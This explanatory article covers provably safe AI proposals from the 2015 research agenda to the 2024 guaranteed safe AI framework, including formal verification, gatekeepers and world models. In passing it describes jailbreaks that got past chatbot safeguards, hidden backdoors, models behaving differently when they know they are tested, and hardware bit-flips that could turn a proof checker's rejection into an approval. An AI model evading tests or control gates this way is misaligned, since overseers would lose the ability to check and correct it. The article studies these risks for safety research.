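# Provably safe AI: the proposals of 2023 and 2024 and the 2015 call for verification

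## What a proof about an AI system says, and what the 2015 research priorities asked for

Provably safe AI is a family of research proposals for building AI systems whose safety rests on mathematical proof, or on a calculated bound on the chance of failure, as well as on testing. The proposals use methods from formal verification, the part of computer science concerned with proving that a program or circuit has a stated property. Most of the debate is about three texts: a 2015 research agenda by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark; a 2023 paper by Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro; and a 2024 framework by a larger group under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute how much it can establish about safety, arguing that a proof applies to a description of a system, while harm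 happens in the world.

### Proving something about a small program

Programmers often need a program that takes two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the number halfway between them, rounded down, for instance to search a sorted list by repeatedly cutting it in half. The obvious code is m = (a + b) / 2. A tester tries 3 and 9 and gets 6, tries 0 and 100 and gets 50, and moves on after a few hundred such cases.

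The program has a bug. Computers often store a whole number in 32 bits, and the largest number that fits (leaving room for a sign) is 2,147,483,647. If a is 1,500,000,000 and b is 2,000,000,000, the sum exceeds that limit and wraps round to a negative number, and the program returns −397,483,648. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a companion to the 2015 agenda, lists integer overflow among the bugs that don't show up in ordinary testing but appear later in larger settings. More testing would help, but it could not realistically cover every case. There are about 2.3 quintillion possible pairs in which neither number is negative and a is no larger than b, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need some 73 years to try them all.

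Formal verification replaces the trial runs with one argument about all the pairs together. The argument needs a model, which is a mathematical description of the system: here, the rules of 32-bit arithmetic, overflow included. It also needs a specification, the property to prove, written in a formal language. A reasonable first attempt is "whenever 0 ≤ a ≤ b, the result m satisfies a ≤ m ≤ b". The code above has no such proof, because the property is false of it. A repaired version, m = a + (b − a) / 2, does have one:

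1. Since 0 ≤ a ≤ b, the difference b − a lies between 0 and b, so the subtraction cannot overflow.
2. Half of that difference, rounded down, lies between 0 and b − a.
3. Adding a therefore gives a number between a and b. That number is no larger than b, which fits in 32 bits, so the addition cannot overflow either.

These three steps cover every case that the model allows, including pairs that nobody will ever type in.

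In practice, software called a verifier searches for such arguments. A verifier is sound if it never declares that a property holds when the property fails in the model. A verifier that tried a million pairs and then printed "verified" would be unsound. A sound verifier may still fail to prove a true property, which wastes time but does no other harm.

Nobody has to trust the tool that found a proof, because the tool can write the proof out as a proof certificate, which a small, simple program can check line by line. The checking is mostly routine, even when finding the proof took great ingenuity or enormous computing power. A certificate that passes the check is as good as any other, even if it came from a careless or hostile source.

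A checked proof still relies on what verification engineers call the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. This includes the checker, the hardware that runs the code, the mathematical model of the machine, and the specification. Someone who modelled a and b as unlimited whole numbers could prove the original, buggy program correct. The proof would contain no mistake, but it would apply only to a machine that does not exist. The specification can also be too weak. A program that ignores b and always returns a satisfies "a ≤ m ≤ b" for every pair, but it doesn't find the midpoint. No checker can catch this, because a checker only compares the program with the specification. A person has to notice that a stricter specification is needed (m must equal half the true sum, rounded down).

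### The conference, the letter and the article

The 2015 agenda grew out of the first conference of the Future of Life Institute, held in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015. The institute is a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Galef (2015), in the institute's *January 2015 Newsletter*, wrote that the conference aimed to find research directions that would help to maximise the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls. Participants commented on a draft agenda, which became the basis of an open letter.

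The letter was issued in January 2015, although the web page that now holds it, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is dated 28 October 2015. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced it on 11 January. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published its own notice the same day, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), which counted over 70 signatories. The October date probably reflects website maintenance. A press release on the institute's grants, Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, has the same October date above a text dated 1 July, and that text refers to the letter as issued in January.

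The agenda appeared in *AI Magazine* that winter as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The magazine version gives the number of signatures on the letter as nearly 7,000. A copy that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) posted under the same title gives the number as over 8,000, and the letter's page now shows 11,251. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, the three founders of DeepMind and Omohundro.

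The thousands of people who signed the letter endorsed a general call for research, and their signatures are not evidence that they expected proofs to make AI safe. The letter recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and mentions formal methods once, in a list that also includes economics, law and philosophy. The attached agenda has a passage on verification, but it presents its topics as examples of such research and warns that they are not exhaustive.

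That passage is in the agenda's computer science section, where Russell and colleagues sorted the ways an AI system can fail into four research areas. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity means making sure that a system that meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders. Control means keeping meaningful human control once the system is running, so that people can still correct their mistakes.

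The four areas depend on one another. Russell and colleagues expected verified low-level software to reduce security holes like Heartbleed and the Bash bug, two recently publicized flaws in widely used software. They added that verification is only as strong as the assumptions underlying the specification. They also used "verification" more loosely than a logician would, to mean methods that give "high confidence" that a system will satisfy formal constraints. This definition allows statistical guarantees as well as strict proofs.

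### Assumptions φ and requirements ψ

The agenda's discussion of validity gives the general form of a verification theorem for an agent, meaning a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them: "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For the repaired midpoint program, φ is the condition that 0 ≤ a ≤ b on a machine with 32-bit arithmetic, and ψ is the condition that the answer lies between a and b.

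Russell and colleagues described two ways an agent with a correct proof of this kind can still turn out badly. The assumption φ may be false in the real world, in which case the theorem doesn't apply and the agent may violate ψ. Or the agent may fully satisfy ψ and still behave in ways that people find highly undesirable.

Their example of a faulty ψ comes from the textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner must clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own dirt container. The best policy under that requirement is to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up for ever. A proof that the robot maximises dirt collected would be correct, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

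The two kinds of failure can also combine, because satisfying ψ may be harmless while φ holds and harmful when it does not. For example, a delivery cart might be proved to reach the loading bay within a minute, assuming the corridor is empty. If there are people in the corridor, a cart that still meets the deadline may do so by running into them. An engineer who examined only ψ would probably miss this danger.

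Russell and colleagues thought that one could not verify the specification itself. A proof needs formal statements of both the thing being checked and what it is checked against, and nobody has written down "beneficial" or "desirable" in a formal language separately from ψ, so there is nothing to check ψ against. They also noted that specification errors are widespread in ordinary software verification, where people commonly find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code. The midpoint program is a small example of this, even though anyone can state its purpose in one line.

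### What looked possible in the short term

Despite these limits, the agenda pointed to two achievements. One was seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs on a computer may do. Its developers had checked the whole kernel mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. The other was HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, to build high-assurance software from the ground up with formal methods. Russell and colleagues first drew the modest conclusion that engineers should be able to run AI systems on verified software of this sort. A verified kernel removes a class of faults in the software beneath an AI system, but it does not make the system's decisions good.

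Russell and colleagues also suggested verifying the designs of AI systems, component by component. Suppose that a car's localisation module provably reports the car's position to within half a metre whenever its sensors work, and that its planner provably keeps one metre from every obstacle whenever the reported position is right to within half a metre. Together, the two theorems guarantee that the car keeps one metre from every obstacle whenever its sensors work, because the first establishes the condition that the second assumes. The agent designs in Russell and Norvig's textbook already separate a system into parts such as predictive models, state estimates, utility functions and policies. But Russell and colleagues wrote that the field lacked the formal "algebra" to define and compare richer designs, those with several layers or a mixture of quick reactions and slow deliberation.

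According to "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015), the most notable difference between AI and ordinary software is that an ordinary program's correctness is defined relative to a fixed and known machine, while a robot works in surroundings that its designer knows only in part. The paper suggests that one solution is to prove that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, which avoids modelling the real environment. But a robot that drives forward when its sensors report a clear path can be correct in this sense while somebody is standing in front of it.

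Partial knowledge is also a reason to let the system learn, and learning makes verification harder still. Statistical learning theory offers so-called ε-δ bounds, or "probably approximately correct" guarantees: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. In the simplest textbook version, a learner picks one rule from a finite set H and the rule fits all its training examples. The guarantee then holds if the number of examples n satisfies

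n ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A small neural network with a million adjustable numbers of 32 bits each can represent up to 2 to the power 32,000,000 different rules, a number whose natural logarithm is about 22 million. For an error rate of one in a thousand decisions, which would still be poor for a car, the formula calls for about 22 billion examples. The formula also assumes that the training examples and the later cases are drawn independently from the same source, which is not true when streets change. Calculations like this underlie the agenda's criticism that such bounds cover mostly unrealistic settings and even there need prohibitively large samples.

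Control theorists had studied controllers that adapt to their surroundings, and computer scientists had studied cyber-physical systems, in which software drives a physical process. Both fields came closer to the problem but did not solve it, and both met the same difficulties of partial knowledge. A few groups had begun to verify neural networks. Researchers also faced the more basic task of proving that a piece of code implements the intended learning algorithm. Russell and colleagues thought much remained to be done before anyone could be confident that a learning agent would learn to meet its design criteria in realistic conditions.

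The *Survey of research questions* discussed more openly the possibility that proof is the wrong tool. It suggests that software engineering standards may be the best route to confidence in large AI systems, or that formal verification may be best in the long run but still cost too much for the leading teams when they become able to build a superintelligence. In that case, more modest work would be useful, such as finding out which kinds of bug are most dangerous or changing programming languages so that a program stops with an error when a number overflows.

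### Self-modifying systems and the physical world

The long-term half of the agenda concerns systems that match or surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The earlier hopes still apply, since verified hardware and low-level software would remove large classes of bugs from these systems, and a good theory of combining components could extend some guarantees to very large systems. Russell and colleagues also raised two problems that are not in the short-term half.

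One concerns systems that modify or improve themselves, possibly many times. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot foresee everything the successor will do, so it has to reason in general terms: the successor will take only actions that T proves safe, and whatever T proves safe is safe, so the successor is safe.

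The problem is in the middle step, because relying on T's safety proofs means relying on T's consistency. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including "this action is safe" for any action. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, a sharper related result, shows that T can prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions that T already proves safe. T therefore gives the agent no general justification for trusting its successor's proofs. The agent could reason in a stronger theory that justifies trusting T, but its successor would then have only the weaker theory T, and the successor's successor would have something weaker still.

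Russell and colleagues stated the obstacle in one sentence and wrote that it was not yet clear whether or how it could be overcome, or whether other verification methods of similar strength would face it too. The obstacle arises when a system has to certify another reasoner at least as strong as itself, so its scope is narrower than Gödel's name may suggest. A proof about a fixed program, such as the midpoint program or seL4, does not require any theory to prove its own soundness. The people verifying the program include the theory in the trusted base.

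The other long-term problem, which is more mundane but more important for the later proposals, is that formal verification is often hard to apply to physical systems, especially those not designed with verification in mind. A specification describes functions and values, while the system is hardware operating in a world with weather and people. The agenda therefore called for a general theory linking functional specifications to physical states of affairs, but did not sketch one. The hope was that such a theory would let people use formal tools to anticipate and control what very capable systems do, and perhaps demonstrate rigorously that a system cannot take certain kinds of action. The proposals of 2023 and 2024 are largely attempts to describe what would fill this gap.

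### The first grants

Soon after the letter, in January 2015, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended another $1,186,000. The call for proposals listed verification first among its computer science topics. The institute received almost 300 applications, and on 1 July Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 teams would share about $7 million over three years. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the final figure for the first round as $6.5 million to 37 researchers.

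Only a few of the project summaries concern formal proof. One team proposed to write the standard algorithms for probabilistic reasoning together with machine-checked proofs that the code obeys the laws of probability. Another planned to take some partial solutions to the self-trust problem that existed only on paper and implement them in theorem-proving software. The computer scientist André Platzer contributed to KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix digital decisions with continuous motion. He also worked with Nathan Fulton on proof certificates for it that others could check independently.

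One grant went to the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, which openly opposed the method. In its summary, IDSIA argued that proofs rest on idealised assumptions that describe the real world inaccurately, that Löb's theorem makes self-modifying systems lose trust in their own descendants, and that finding a provably beneficial self-improvement takes either tremendous foresight or an intractable search. It proposed letting a system change itself in small, reversible steps and testing each one against experience. In the years after the first grants, attention in AI safety moved mostly to other methods, such as training systems on human feedback and testing how they behave.

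## Supporters who want proof down to the hardware: Tegmark and Omohundro in 2023

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) called training on human feedback valuable but inadequate. The paper's subtitle is "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. They proposed that nobody should run such a system, or any machine it could use to do serious damage, without a machine-checked proof that the system or machine meets requirements set by people.

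### An opponent that looks for the gap

Tegmark (2023) explained the premise in a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*. Guardrails try to avoid harm, he said, but "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent opponent or a person using superintelligence. Suppose that one input in a trillion triggers a flaw in a server. Ordinary use and random testing will probably both miss it, but an attacker who can read the code and reason about it may go straight to that input, and can then use it every time. Failure rates from testing or everyday use are therefore a poor guide to what such an attacker could do.

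Tegmark and Omohundro concluded that the harm must be impossible under physical law, like a perpetual motion machine. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is physically impossible. They also pointed out that an AI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions, so people can put the checks on the machines that act. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, have it made and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips running it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each operate only with a proof of safety, regardless of the AGI's goals.

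### Proof-carrying code and provable contracts

Their basic component is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A supplier sends a program with a formal proof that running it satisfies a stated specification, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. A supplier could send the repaired midpoint program with its three-step argument in this way. Proof-carrying code was originally used for properties such as type safety (roughly, that a program never mistakes one kind of data for another). Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to prove much more ambitious properties. They thought it quite easy, for example, to write a formal specification that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

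Producing such code requires discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the program and finding the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over everything except the specification, which they wanted people to write with AI help. Nobody would need to understand the program or the proof, because a checker would verify the proof. The AI must not write the checker, but a checker for proofs in the Metamath language takes only about 300 lines of Python, which a person can read.

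A provable contract extends the check to physical actions through secure hardware, which lets a device act only once the hardware has confirmed that the action complies with a formal specification. The idea generalises blockchain "smart contracts", programs that carry out a transaction when coded conditions hold. A drone's contract might require a valid cryptographic signature and a proof about the flight software before the motors start. "Meta-contracts" would limit how people create and change other contracts, for instance by specifying a voting procedure.

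Tegmark and Omohundro used the term "provably compliant hardware" for devices that provably meet a specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and a GPU that runs only proof-carrying code. Most AI systems run on GPUs. They would apply this approach first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains. Regulation would resemble drug approval, except that the chips would enforce it automatically.

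Proofs about larger systems would rest on proofs about their parts, as in the 2015 agenda's component-based approach to design, but they would now also cover the chip. A program's proof assumes that the chip executes instructions correctly, which a separate proof about the chip has to establish. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that, for software, the guarantees of compliant hardware are like laws of physics. But a chip is a physical object, and someone has to show that it behaves as the proof assumes.

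### Why the proof has to include the hardware

Chip companies have long used formal methods, but mostly to check the logic of digital circuits. An attacker can also exploit a chip's physics. Tegmark and Omohundro cited a backdoor that someone could hide in a chip as an extra capacitor. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually gives the attacker access.

An attack called Rowhammer doesn't require a sabotaged chip. Omohundro raised it in 2024, in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*. A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. A program that accesses the same rows repeatedly and quickly enough can flip bits in neighbouring rows that it never accessed.

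With a = 3 and b = 9, the midpoint program should return 6. If Rowhammer flips the bit of b that stands for 1,024, b becomes 1,033 and the program returns 518. The code is correct and its proof contains no error. But the proof relies on an assumption common to almost all reasoning about programs, which Berger and Naseredini (2026) state in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*: reading or writing one memory location does not modify others. Rowhammer violates this assumption, which is φ in the terms of the 2015 agenda.

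AI hardware is vulnerable too. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of an NVIDIA GPU. The attack flipped only eight bits across four memory banks, but one flip cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. It changed the exponent of one of the model's weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes. On a shared GPU, one user could do this to another user's model. Error-correcting memory can reduce the risk, but it can slow the model by up to 10%. A GPU that checks proofs would also have to store each result in memory, so the same kind of attack might turn a rejection into an approval.

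Omohundro thought that a full solution to Rowhammer would probably need a formal model of the memory chip, including its electromagnetic and material physics. Engineers could use that model to identify every dangerous pattern of access and translate software into versions that provably avoid those patterns. Berger and Naseredini have since done part of this work. They modelled a simple programming language in which any read or write may flip bits with some probability, and used the proof assistant Lean to prove that a well-known defence works. If a program's variables are so far apart in physical memory that access to one cannot disturb another, the program behaves exactly as it would without Rowhammer, whatever the probabilities of bit flips. However, the model leaves out the chip's internals and semiconductor physics. It assumes that the variables are far enough apart, and somebody would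 have to establish the necessary distance for each kind of chip.

### Turning a trained network into ordinary code

The proposal also needs AI software that people can verify. Tegmark and Omohundro thought the inside of a language model was far too messy to verify, and they expected that powerful systems in a provably safe world would generally not be neural networks. They called this view controversial. They reasoned that networks are valuable because they learn well, but ordinary software can be just as efficient at carrying out what they have learned. People could therefore use a network to discover an algorithm, rewrite it as ordinary code, prove the code correct and run only that code.

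An AI might write the code directly, but Tegmark and Omohundro worried that turning all of its knowledge into code might require AGI, and by then it could be too late. They proposed instead that another AI examine the trained network from the inside. This builds on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues (2024) automated the process for small problems in *Opening the AI black box*. They used recurrent networks, which read a list item by item and pass a few numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. For each task, they searched for the smallest network that got every answer in a test batch right, then simplified it. One network learned to add two binary numbers, reading a pair of digits at a time. Its hidden states fell into four tight clusters, as one would expect if the network was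 storing two bits. One bit was the output digit and the other was the carry.

Once the clusters have labels, a table can describe the whole network by giving the next state for every combination of state and input. The software then looks for short formulas that reproduce the table. For addition, it found the usual rule for adding in columns. The output digit is 1 if an odd number of the three incoming bits (two digits and a carry) are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are.

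The method, called MIPS, produced a fully correct Python program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when it had to infer the rule from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The team had discarded any task that its networks failed to learn perfectly, so the score measures only how often MIPS could extract an algorithm that a network had already learned. The networks were tiny, with hidden states that ranged from a single number, for 16 of the tasks, to 81 numbers. MIPS solved no task that needed more than seven. It also failed on some of the smallest networks, including one that used a single hidden number to track the largest number seen so far. Some networks were too noisy for the method, and others stored information in continuous quantities that do not form clusters.

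The team formally verified one of the 32 programs, the adder, using the programming and verification language Dafny. In his December 2023 talk, Tegmark described this as a proof that the algorithm correctly adds "any numbers whatsoever". The published proof covers only inputs of exactly ten bits, and people had to write the annotations that Dafny needed. There are 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers, so testing them all would take a laptop seconds and provide the same certainty. The specification also drops the last carry, so the verified answer to 1,000 + 100 is 76. The work shows that the steps from network to verified program can be joined up. It is very weak evidence that they would work for a large language model, partly because translation and conversation, unlike addition, have no exact definition to verify against. Michaud and colleagues themselves called the work a modest first attempt.

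Tegmark had some reasons for optimism about scale. In 2023 he suggested that most of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model store facts, which would leave a much smaller set of algorithms to verify. By November 2025 he was emphasising the direct method. In a second talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed that people write specifications and powerful networks write both the code and the proofs. He conjectured that more intelligent networks can turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. If so, the method will work best with the most capable networks, but people will have to build and contain those networks before they have the verified code, which was the worry in the 2023 paper.

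### The challenge problems

Tegmark and Omohundro ended their paper with thirteen research problems. Progress has been clearest on those about software, which include automating formal verification and building large collections of verified programs. In 2025 Tegmark reported that language models could prove correct 96% of the programs in a Dafny test, up from 68% a year earlier. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* described a new benchmark for writing verified code, with 6,174 previously unused tasks. Tegmark's group was also verifying the messaging app Signal, which fits the paper's call for useful applications. MIPS and its 62 tasks are a small attempt at two more of the problems, automating interpretability and creating benchmarks for it.

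Two of the problems are to extend verification to programs that reason with probabilities and to quantum computers. In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro still listed a verified library for probabilistic programming among the things to build, but not quantum verification. Another problem is to create institutions whose rules provably give people and companies good incentives.

Five problems concern physical systems. They call for:

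- a general framework for provably compliant hardware;
- formal models of tamper detection, ideally covering every physically possible attack;
- sensors whose readings are provably valid;
- hardware designs that inspectors can check for hidden flaws;
- networks of devices that provably withstand attack.

The hardware framework is close to what the 2015 agenda had asked for, a theory that links formal specifications to physical states of affairs. Eight years later it was still an open problem, although the rest of the 2023 proposal, including its suggested applications, depends on it. One application is a GPU that stops working unless it receives a steady supply of digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut down an AI system by withholding them.

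Goldhaber and Omohundro's list includes a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to be a co-author of the 2024 framework, bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that a formally verified design and at least three physical copies of the lock would not exist by the end of 2026. Goldhaber later put his own chances of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. This is evidence that few people were working on the problem, but not much evidence about whether such a lock is possible.

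### Is it the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro based their "only path" claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. This is a different result from the incompleteness theorem, which causes trouble for self-modifying systems. They argued that because even the largest computer has a finite number of states, there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof. Since a powerful AGI may well find that way and a malicious one will exploit it, they concluded that humanity needs technology with a safety proof.

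The logic is right for a finite machine with a complete formal description. In principle, one could list every state the machine can reach, and the list would either include an unsafe state or prove that there is none. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof can avoid listing them, as the midpoint proof does, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a short proof exists or that anyone will find it. Any proof also applies only to the machine as described, and the description may leave out something like Rowhammer.

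The argument therefore explains why a proof would be valuable without showing that anyone can obtain one. Proof could be the only way to guarantee safety and still be impossible. Yampolskiy (2020) had already argued in *On Controllability of AI* that people could not prove an AGI safe even if they built a safe one. He quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that a provably safe AGI was feasible and noted that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics changed.

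Tegmark and Omohundro agreed that people could not realistically prove things about very complex AI systems, but answered that a powerful AI would find the proofs. In a reply to the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro added that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. On this view, the AGI has to produce a program or a plan of control and a proof that it meets the safety requirements, so nobody has to prove anything about the AGI itself. If the AGI can't do this, Omohundro wrote, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". This is a good answer to the complaint that large networks are too complicated to verify, but it still requires a safety specification and an adequate model of the setting.

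Another participant in that discussion thought the rule would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it covered every potentially dangerous use. Tegmark and Omohundro had accepted that the cost might be very large. They put the world's annual output at $105 trillion and asked whether human survival was worth $1 trillion, or $50 trillion. A global hardware standard would also prevent anyone from gaining an advantage by skipping the proofs. But getting every maker of powerful chips to adopt that standard is a political task, and they argue in the same paper that normal political processes cannot stop people from misusing open AI models.

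Even if proofs are possible, calling them the "only" path requires an argument that everything else fails. Tegmark and Omohundro argued against training on human feedback by citing a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that a model remains open to adversarial prompts if training weakens bad behaviour without removing it. They wrote that testing can reveal problems but cannot establish that there are none. Care at the leading companies does not help once a model's weights are public, and the weights of one Meta model had leaked within a week of its release to researchers. Goldhaber and Omohundro later added that a pause in AI development would not be stable, because other countries could carry on. A reader replied that even a temporary pause would buy time.

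These weaknesses are serious, but they show only that none of these methods gives certainty on its own. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that a system could be safe without a written proof, but objected that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a capable adversary can fake. They also held that supporters of other approaches should explain how they "guarantee success". If a guarantee means a proof, then almost by definition only proof can provide one. The title makes a larger claim, about control, and someone who would accept a very low risk of failure has no reason to agree with it. Drug regulators, whom the paper offers as a model, approve medicines on statistical evidence from clinical trials.

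Tegmark allowed for a weaker standard in his December 2023 talk, arguing that AGI should be illegal without provable safety bounds, or "without quantitative safety bounds at least". In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, conceded that their approach might not be the only route to such guarantees. They did not concede that a guarantee was unnecessary, since the alternative they named was to extract interpretable policies from trained networks, which is close to what MIPS does.

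## Supporters who want guarantees relative to a world model: the 2024 framework

The 2024 framework began at the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and David Dalrymple, who works at the British funding agency ARIA, realised that they had similar research plans. With thirteen others they published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in May 2024 and revised it that July. They wanted powerful AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to show with high confidence that a system is safe, and outsiders could challenge the assumptions behind the claim.

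### The case against relying on tests

Companies mostly check a new model by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour. Red-teaming cannot show that no faults remain, as Tegmark and Omohundro had already objected. Skalse and colleagues noted that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

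Tests can still provide an estimate of the failure rate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, the paper infers that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That is slightly generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure, and the usual 95% upper limit would be about three failures per million miles. A bigger problem is that the estimate only applies to conditions like those in the test. Other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and the estimate would then no longer hold.

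Engineers can get lower failure rates by combining parts. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss an obstacle at most once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, both will miss it at most once in a million times. But fog could blind both at once, so this calculation also relies on an assumption about the world, that the failures are independent.

The assumption that conditions in use will resemble those in testing is especially doubtful for advanced AI. A system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Bengio later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the most advanced models already behave differently when they know they are being tested. Powerful AI would also change the world it operates in, so Skalse and colleagues thought developers should expect conditions to shift.

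"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" compares AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, although bridge engineers achieved that reduction without machine-checked proofs. The paper recommends keeping tests alongside other methods, with model-based guarantees for the systems that could do the most damage.

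### What counts as guaranteed safe

A guaranteed safe (GS) AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The definition has three conditions:

- The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This may be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computing time.
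- The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it cannot be exact, it should if possible allow for more than will really happen.

Without a world model, a verifier can usually check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. That was enough for the midpoint program, but not for medical advice. Whether advice does harm depends on what the patient does next and how the patient's body reacts, so the world model has to describe both.

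The July version gives a more formal definition in its second appendix. The main text still sends readers to the first, which now contains a definition of harm, so that definition was probably a late addition. The formal version has four parts:

- A policy π takes everything the AI system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action.
- A world model m takes the state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system will observe.
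- A specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no accident happens.
- A verifier V takes the same two things and computes or estimates that number. Its answer is a set, such as "between 0.9999 and 1".

The four together are a GS AI system if V(π, m) lies in a permissible set. The world model can return several distributions because its builders may not know which is right. The verifier may also run indefinitely and keep improving its estimate. (The appendix has the set of possible values growing with time, which looks like a slip, since a better estimate should narrow it.)

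The requirement that m resemble the real world appears in the third condition of the informal definition but not in the formal version. The practical value of any guarantee depends on that resemblance.

### A water tank with a gatekeeper

Suppose an AI system controls the pump on a water tank, and the level must stay between 0 and 10 units. At each step the system chooses a flow u between −1 and 1. Rain, leaks and people using taps add a disturbance d, which the engineers believe is never larger than 0.1 in either direction. The world model is

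next level = level + u + d, with d between −0.1 and 0.1,

and the specification is that the level stays between 0 and 10 at every step.

A gatekeeper sits between the AI system and the pump, and lets an output take effect only if the output passes verification. Here it admits u only if level + u lies between 0.1 and 9.9. The proof that this is enough goes by induction:

1. The level starts between 0 and 10.
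2. Suppose that it is between 0 and 10 at some step. The gatekeeper can then always find a flow to admit, because moving the level as far as possible towards 5 makes level + u land between 1 and 9.
3. Whatever flow the gatekeeper admits, level + u is between 0.1 and 9.9. The disturbance changes this by at most 0.1, so the next level is between 0 and 10.
4. The level is therefore in range at the first step, and in range at each later step because it was in range at the one before.

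The proof does not depend on how the AI system chooses its flows, so the system could be a neural network that nobody understands, or one that is trying to flood the building. Skalse and colleagues stressed this advantage and used it to distinguish their approach from older ideas for "boxing" an AI. Boxing limits the channels through which an AI can affect the world, while their approach lets the AI's outputs through only if they are formally verified.

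The engineers also need to verify a fallback for the pump to use when a proposal is rejected, such as the move towards 5 in step 2. Leaving the pump off is not always safe, because at a level of 9.95 a disturbance of 0.1 would push the tank over 10.

Suppose that a storm produces a disturbance of 0.2 when the level is 9.5 and the AI system proposes a flow u of 0.4. Level + u is 9.9, so the gatekeeper admits the flow. The storm then raises the level to 10.1 and the tank overflows. The proof that the level stays in range is still correct, but it assumes that disturbances never exceed 0.1, and this assumption, the φ of the 2015 agenda, was false.

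The engineers could admit only flows that put level + u between 0.2 and 9.8, and the same proof would then cover disturbances of up to 0.2. But they would have to know about the storms first, and a wider margin leaves less of the tank usable. If disturbances can exceed 1, no gatekeeper can maintain the guarantee, because the pump cannot keep up with a long enough run of them.

### Levels of world model and verifier

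Skalse and colleagues ranked world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
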